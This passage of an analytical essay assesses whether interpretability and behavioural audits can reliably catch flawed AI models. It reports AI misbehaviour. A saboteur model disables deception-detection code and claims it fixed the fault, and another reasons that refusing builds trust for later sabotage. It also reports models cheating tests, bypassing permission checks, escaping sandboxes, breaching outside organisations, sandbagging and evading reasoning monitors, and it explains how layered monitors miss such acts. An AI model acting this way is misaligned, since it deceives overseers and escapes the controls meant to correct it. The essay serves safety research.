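| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the network. In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. The model can also write the user's next message, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide as the assistant. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the results. Without the helper, the tools did no better than plain chat.

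The tools that used the model's internals did worse than these three. SAEs and the logit lens both gave little overall benefit. The logit lens turns activations from partway through the network into predictions of the next word. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language, beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The five internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that learned from documents and had the milder training, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with the tougher training. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the tougher training. On those, the average success rate across set-ups was 22.2 per cent, and no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more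 than 2.1 points.

This pattern probably helps explain why interpretability tools looked so important in 2025. Marks and his colleagues had also trained their model on documents about the behaviour, and in AuditBench internal tools helped most with models trained that way.

### A correct clue that went nowhere

Internal tools sometimes helped. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when specific legislation came up. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat. With SAEs, the investigator saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. But the investigator found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the outside tools.

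In another case the SAE gave a correct clue, but it didn't lead the investigator to the fault. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a suspicion, and much harder to think of the right suspicion.

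Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation, because the steered models often falsely confessed to bad behaviour and the investigator followed those leads.

The experiment may underrate internal methods in two ways. Haiku 4.5 is not a strong investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow the gap between finding evidence and using it. They also ran the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles on only 50 general prompts, which were unlikely to activate a feature for Russian foreign policy. On the other hand, the researchers had no reason to want a poor result for interpretability. Most of them, including Marks, work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They also filtered and tuned the internal tools considerably before the test.

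Outside methods have failed too. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a 2025 game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, outside access was not enough to identify those models. This supports the search for better methods, but it doesn't show that an internal method would have worked.

### Catching an overt saboteur

In January 2026 Anthropic tested a reduced version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, and two were benign. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors.

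An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and he got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to fix repeated crashes in a program that monitored other AI systems for deception. The saboteur made the detection functions return nothing and reported that it had fixed the fault.

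On its own, the automated tester found only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging the scores across thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, hid the evidence. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

This audit succeeded by examining what the models did and wrote, including their written reasoning. One saboteur refused an improper request to release another model, but had reasoned that refusing would build trust and so give it more freedom to do damage later. Its behaviour looked exemplary, and only the reasoning revealed its intent. A model that reasoned without writing anything down could have passed with the same behaviour. Amodei wants an internal scan to catch such a model, but Treutlein and colleagues did not test one. They recommend further games with saboteurs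 that hide their intentions, do subtler damage or recognise tests.

### What Anthropic's system cards credit to internal methods

Anthropic set the 2027 goal, so its system cards are a natural place to look for progress, and they regularly include internal methods. After steering against evaluation awareness exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave a similar procedure its own section in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, then repeated several kinds of evaluation, including the automated audit and tests for deception and flattery. They also estimated how often the model suspected a test without mentioning it.

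This procedure produced what looks like the clearest warning from an internal method before a release. According to All Things How, a website that summarised the card for Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in that model than in earlier ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the transcripts in the ordinary audit mentioned being tested, so someone reading them could easily have missed the effect. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model before fully resolving it. The warning was also ambiguous, because suppressing these representations may itself cause some deception, as it may have done in Sonnet 4.5.

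More often, somebody first noticed a problem in a model's behaviour, and internal methods then helped to interpret it. For example, the early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, and the natural language autoencoder pointed to the cause. Similarly, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Anthropic had already seen the behaviour, but the behaviour alone could not show this awareness, which matters because a model that deletes files by mistake needs a different remedy from one that knows it shouldn't.

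Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, shows that much detection still happens without interpretability. Monitoring of the model's use within Anthropic caught rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. All these cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. An external tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. The automated audit found the model slightly worse behaved overall than Claude Opus 5.

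Analyses of the model's internals take up about four of the card's roughly 210 pages. They come under a heading about the reliability of the alignment assessment, so Anthropic presents them as a check on its other evidence. The card's summary attributes none of its alignment findings to them. It does report that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected, which is a reason to want better analyses of internals.

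*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a reader's critique of an earlier card, argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that Anthropic's evaluators are mostly models from the same family as the one they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An internal method that relied on different assumptions would be valuable even if it detected fewer problems. Natural language autoencoders offer only limited independence, because Anthropic makes them from copies of the model under study.

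### How the failures of 2026 came to light

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could not see the agents' activations, so it can only have noticed the attack through its effects. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

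These failures happened while developers were testing their models, so even a perfect scan run just before public release would have come too late. Developers would have had to run it before giving the models tools that could reach the outside world.

OpenAI later shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Behavioural testing stopped this release, but it is unclear from the reported reason whether interpretability methods also contributed.

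In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. If its internal methods could have shown that the models were sound, these incidents should have shaken its confidence less.

### What "reliably" would require

Suppose a scan finds all 30 of 30 planted flaws. A scan that misses one flaw in ten would do this about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042), so the result only just shows, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the miss rate is below one in ten. The exact upper limit is 9.5 per cent. If the scan missed one flaw, the researchers would need to test it on 46 flaws in total to support the same claim. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 would take 299 flaws with no misses.

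The published games are much smaller. Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught all three saboteurs and wrongly flagged neither of the two benign models. But a method that misses up to 63 per cent of saboteurs would have at least a 5 per cent chance of catching all three, and the same is true of a method with a false alarm rate of up to 78 per cent flagging neither benign model. AuditBench is large enough to give precise figures, but all its models have a planted behaviour, so it can't measure false alarms.

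False alarms matter most when a flaw is rare. Take a scan that catches 90 per cent of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound ones, and suppose that 1 model in 100 has the flaw. Among 10,000 models:

- 100 have the flaw, and the scan flags 90 of them;
- 9,900 are sound, and the scan flags 495 of them;
- so 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15 per cent.

If half the models had the flaw, about 95 per cent of the same scan's alarms would be correct. A method can therefore look excellent on common flaws, such as flattery, even if most of its alarms for a rare one, such as a hidden intention to sabotage, are false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would make about 90 per cent of alarms correct even for the rare flaw.

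A clean result from the original scan is more informative. It would lower the estimated chance of the flaw from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, if the scan catches real flaws as often as planted ones.

A low share of correct alarms would be tolerable if each alarm were easy to check, as is often the case when the scan identifies a specific behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic built another agent that writes tests for a described behaviour, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A successful run in AuditBench could include nine wrong guesses, and an agent like this could rule out many of them. But the check fails when a model behaves well because it recognises the test. A scan would be most useful for such a model, but its alarms would also be hardest to confirm.

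### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers who run these games all warn that planted flaws may be unrepresentative. They usually plant a flaw through brief extra training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, interpretable part of what the model represents, while a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

Some auditing methods depend on that concentration. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a technique that subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the main direction of change in each block of weights. This isolates a planted behaviour because the extra training teaches the model little else. In a commercial model, the difference between two stages of training also includes everything else the model learned, such as new skills and a new tone,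 so the fault might not be in the main direction of change.

Participants in auditing games also know more than real auditors. They know that there is probably something to find, and in AuditBench they know that there is one main thing. Bowman had to allow for benign models, but he was looking for a specific kind of fault. A developer doesn't know in advance whether its new model has a fault, and the model may have several small faults that distract from a serious one.

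Planted flaws may in some ways be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, while a model with a natural flaw might admit it. The benign models in the saboteur game also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated tester would have caught all three without help if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

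Whether tests on planted flaws overstate or understate a method's ability therefore depends on the fault. They probably overstate it for methods that look for concentrated changes, and may understate it for methods that rely on a model's candour. The scores don't show, in either case, how well a method would detect a fault that a model has learned to hide without anyone intending it. Barez and colleagues conclude only that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

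### A result that would meet the goal

A convincing test would include both planted and naturally occurring flaws. For the planted part, several groups would use different training methods to build at least 50 flawed models, along with a larger number of sound ones, and an outside body would keep the record of which were which. Anthropic's auditors would define in advance what counts as an alarm. A second team with the same time and budget would work without access to the models' internals. Catching at least 90 per cent of the flawed models, with few enough false alarms for staff to check every one, could reasonably count as "reliably" finding problems. Comparing the two teams' results would show whether interpretability accounted for the auditors' success.

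The natural part would test whether the scan finds most problems. Before each release, the developer would lodge a sealed list of the scan's findings, which the outside body would later compare with the serious problems found by other means. The comparison would also give an estimate of how many problems nobody had found. Suppose the scan had flagged 20 real problems and everyone else had found 30, with 10 on both lists. The scan would then have caught a third of the problems that others found. If it had also caught a third of the problems nobody else found, there would be about 60 in total, and 20 would remain undiscovered. A scan that had caught 20 of the others' 30 would have met the goal on an ordinary reading of "most".

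The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. They probably aren't, because both find obvious faults more easily, and the resulting overlap would make the scan look better than it is. The planted models can be used to check this, because the outside body knows how many of their flaws both teams missed.

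## Is partial understanding enough, and is there time for more?

A scan that caught nine in ten flawed models would still miss one in ten. Anyone who wants assurance about a model has to decide how much of it can stay unexplained. Neel Nanda addressed this question in May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability. He explained why he no longer believed that only interpretability could lead to highly reliable safeguards against powerful AI.

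### Why Nanda stopped expecting guarantees

Nanda accepted Amodei's point that a deceptive model would deceive its testers too. But he thought people who made this argument were holding behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has deep flaws of its own. Superposition and the errors of the best tools would prevent confident conclusions even about a model that did not try to disguise its activations.

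Nanda tentatively defined high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without a breakthrough, he expected neither approach to reach that level for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In an interview with Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he compared the task to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. Segerie quotes an earlier, more optimistic list in which Nanda thought researchers might plausibly detect deception by looking at random bits of a model and identifying circuits.

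Nanda still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several. Developers could also have another model read the chain of thought, or edit it so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested. They could put one question to many copies and compare the answers, or set traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. These safeguards are worth using even if they wouldn't work on a superintelligence, because the first systems able to transform the world will probably be easier to control and could still do great harm.

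### The case that half an explanation is worth little

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had taken a much more demanding view in August 2023. In a comment under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he wrote that mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful". He thought researchers would need to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model well enough to account for 90 per cent of the optimisation that went into it. Roughly, a model rebuilt from the explanations would have to perform as well as the original would have with 90 per cent of its training computation.

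This is much harder than explaining 90 per cent of a model's performance, because the last gains in performance take most of the computation. Suppose ten times more computation cuts a model's prediction error by 21 per cent. A model trained with a tenth of the computation then has only 26 per cent more error. If researchers replace a network's parts with their explanations and its error rises by 26 per cent, they have explained only the performance that a tenth of the computation achieves. Greenblatt's standard would allow a rise of about 1 per cent. He thought well-known work on units that detect curves in images had explained about half of the performance at stake, and probably well under 10 per cent of the optimisation.

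He expected the full explanation to be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion weights, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. People could read that much: at two minutes a page, it would take one person a little over three working years, or forty people about a month. The hard part is writing that many correct pages. Nearly three years after the comment, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a working rule for 15 per cent of randomly chosen weights, in a small model that OpenAI had built to be readable.

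Greenblatt's demand covers only bottom-up work, which builds from neurons and circuits towards an overall account. He thought it was clearer how top-down methods could be useful without such complete success. Most probes and steering vectors are top-down, so he and Nanda could recommend many of the same safeguards. They disagree about the value of an incomplete catalogue of features and circuits. The first speaker in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue among researchers, is also sceptical but accepts that a method can start far from useful and slowly improve until it is useful.

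### What the messy part could contain

Nanda and his colleagues are willing to settle for less than Greenblatt's standard. They want to learn how much they can achieve with a network's legible structure, and they accept strategies that ignore the long tail of messy rules of thumb or bound it, which means showing that it can't change the outcome by more than a tolerable amount.

A small average error can hide large errors in particular cases. In the invented case of the company choosing a supplier, researchers traced 15 of the 20 points of bias to one feature and left 5 unexplained. If those 5 points were spread evenly over all contracts, the company might accept them. But they could also come from a model that always picks firm Q on one contract in ten, a bias of 50 points on those contracts. If those were the largest contracts, the unexplained bias would be the most expensive part of the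 fault.

That is Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about edge cases, and it applies even to accidental faults. Deception makes the problem worse, because a model that understood how people check it might misbehave in exactly the cases their checks miss. Engineers can ignore small effects in a bridge because nothing makes it fail specifically in the cases their calculations leave out.

One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* imagined an extreme case, a model that encrypts its thoughts and passes every test. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that behaviour no practical inspection could uncover is possible in principle, but that the networks training produces are a special class, and the algorithms they learn are far from perfectly secret. This is a reasonable presumption about training, but it is weaker if a capable model has both the motive and the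 skill to choose how it reasons.

Anthropic's J-space experiments also give DeepMind's picture some support, since a part of the activations that accounts for at most a tenth of their variance seemed to carry much of the model's complex reasoning. Deceiving people over many steps takes complex reasoning, so it may well pass through the legible part, though a learned response to one rare phrase need not.

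A model may also have no deceptive thought to find yet. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher whom Segerie quotes, points out that a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for finding itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model might cooperate because that is a good policy while somebody is clearly watching, then seize power when an opportunity came, without ever having planned to. An accurate scan of its current thoughts would show no deception. To predict the betrayal, researchers would need to know how the model would reason in situations it had never encountered, which is closer to what Greenblatt and Gao want.

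### Why a weak second check can beat a strong one

Combining imperfect safeguards helps only to the extent that they miss different things. Suppose a model commits 1,000 harmful acts, and a monitor that reads its written reasoning misses 200. The value of a second check depends on how many of those 200 it catches.

| Second check | Share it misses on its own | How many of the 200 it misses | Missed by both |
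|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and independent | 20% | 40 | 4% |
| Strong, with the same blind spots | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| Strong, with mostly the same blind spots | 20% | 150 | 15% |
| Weak but independent | 60% | 120 | 12% |

The weak check in the last row misses most harmful acts but still helps more than the strong one above it. This is why evidence from a model's internals is worth having even when it is poor, and Nanda lists such "decorrelated evidence" among the field's particular strengths. Adding a check also increases false alarms. If each of two independent checks wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent acts, together they flag nearly 10 per cent.

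Five independent checks that each miss 20 per cent of harmful acts would together miss about 0.03 per cent, which is within the 0.1 per cent that Nanda's 99.9 per cent allows. But if 2 per cent of harmful acts escape every check for a shared reason, for instance because the model knows it is being watched, adding more checks cannot bring the total missed below 2 per cent.

Extra evidence can even make a single check worse. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, checked records of what GPT-6 Astra had done and failed to flag 19 per cent of those that contained violations. When it also received the full chain of thought, it failed to flag 51 per cent. The written reasoning may have included plausible excuses for actions that deserved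 investigation, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the change or give the number of records.

The developer could have avoided the loss by keeping the judgements separate. If one monitor is given only the actions, another is also given the reasoning, and an alarm from either counts, the pair can't miss more than 19 per cent of the same records. The Institute also warned that models from one family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the Institute said made its evaluations less effective.

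Evidence from activations isn't necessarily independent, because a probe trained on examples that a language model labelled can inherit that model's mistakes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that nobody knew how probe-based monitors would hold up in use, because people had not yet had much opportunity to attack them.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI now combines several checks. Activation probes come first, then models that review reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read a whole transcript before a person decides what to do. How such layers are connected matters as much as how good they are. If two independent layers each miss 20 per cent of harmful acts, together they miss 4 per cent when the reviewers see everything. When the reviewers see only what the probes flag, both layers must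 catch an act, so together they miss 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the record of the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September it caught a live incident, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

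### The chain of thought becomes harder to read

When Nanda wrote his essay, he thought reading the chain of thought was an easier win than interpretability. Two months later, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) called reading the chain of thought a promising but possibly fragile opportunity, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

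A model's written reasoning was never a full record of how it reached its answer. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that these figures understate how much readers can learn from the reasoning, because a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it.

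OpenAI was still encouraged in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on demand. A model that can't do this will find it hard to keep a plan out of the text.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text. It also stressed that the evasion tests were adversarial, and that in its alignment evaluations Astra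 broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, was "deeply worried", because monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

The trend may be hard to stop. In November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. The first improved as base models got better at predicting text. Training by reward and training on model-generated text could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. If so, ordinary progress would weaken the safeguard even if no model tried to deceive anyone.

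Model architecture adds to the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used a looped design in which part of the reasoning isn't expressed in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that earlier coverage had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited how far it took the design. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues had said that detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers was extremely important, but hard to study productively because nobody knew what such models would look like.

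These changes strengthen the case for working on internals, and Amodei's premise that outward evidence would fail seems more plausible than it did in 2025. They don't show that the work has to be ambitious. Lindsey responded by making it a priority to monitor activations for misalignment that a model never puts into words, which requires a reliable detector more than a complete account of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott could propose representation engineering for the same job. Nanda's approach loses one of its best simple methods, though by his own rule that loss justifies trying more complicated ones.

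### How much time is left

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 4 December, thezvi was describing GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model. If researchers need a year to explain a model, it will be several versions behind by the time they finish. This pace favours methods that people can reapply to each new model in days, such as probes and steering vectors. It hurts the ambitious programme unless understanding carries over from one model to the next, as Gao hopes.

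Pacing frontier AI development, as Amodei called for in 2026, would help full reverse-engineering most, because it needs the most time. The reader who defended ambitious work in the comments on Gao's post thought it could still succeed in time, partly because powerful AI might be more than a few years away and partly because AI systems might do much of the work.

Without that labour, the task looks hopeless. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they examined by hand, in small models designed to be readable. If a commercial model has a million circuits (Amodei expected millions) and each takes a day, explaining the model would take 4,000 person-years. The 150 or so full-time researchers Eric Ho counted in 2025 would need about 27 years.

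Nanda made an explicit exception for this possibility in 2025, saying he couldn't predict what a vast amount of expert work by AI systems would produce. He could imagine them inspecting every feature of an SAE in detail, but suspected that their time might be better spent overseeing other AI systems.

Abundant AI labour helps Gao's programme more than most others, because his tests are mechanical and the score doesn't depend on who wrote the explanation. Researchers could therefore use explanations from an AI system they didn't fully trust. However, an explanation could still pass while leaving out some rare situation, and such a system may have a reason to leave things out.

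So far, AI investigators such as Anthropic's auditing agent have been better at doing large amounts of work than at exercising judgement. Automation also speeds up the development of new models, so it gives interpretability more time only if it speeds up explaining models more than building them.

### Two measurements that would decide it

To test Greenblatt's claim, researchers could plant deceptive behaviour in small readable models, explain 20, 50, 80 and then 95 per cent of each, and ask auditors to find the behaviour using only the explanations. If the auditors' success rose steadily, partial understanding would be useful, as Nanda and Marks expect. If it stayed flat until the explanations were nearly complete, it would be a mistake to judge the ambitious programme by early results or to expect much from a half-finished catalogue. For now, this test is possible only in models far smaller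 than those people worry about.

It is easier to check on a leading model whether evidence from internals is independent of evidence from monitoring a model's reasoning. OpenAI has run tests in which Astra, when told to, evaded the monitors that read its reasoning. Researchers could run activation probes on those transcripts and publish the share the probes catch, along with how often they raise false alarms on ordinary transcripts. If the probes caught half of what the monitors missed, they would halve the remaining risk, at least for models told to evade, and would justify Nanda's portfolio even if nobody understood Astra any better. If the probes caught almost nothing, the two kinds of evidence would be failing on the same cases, and developers would have much less reason to trust a clean result from both.
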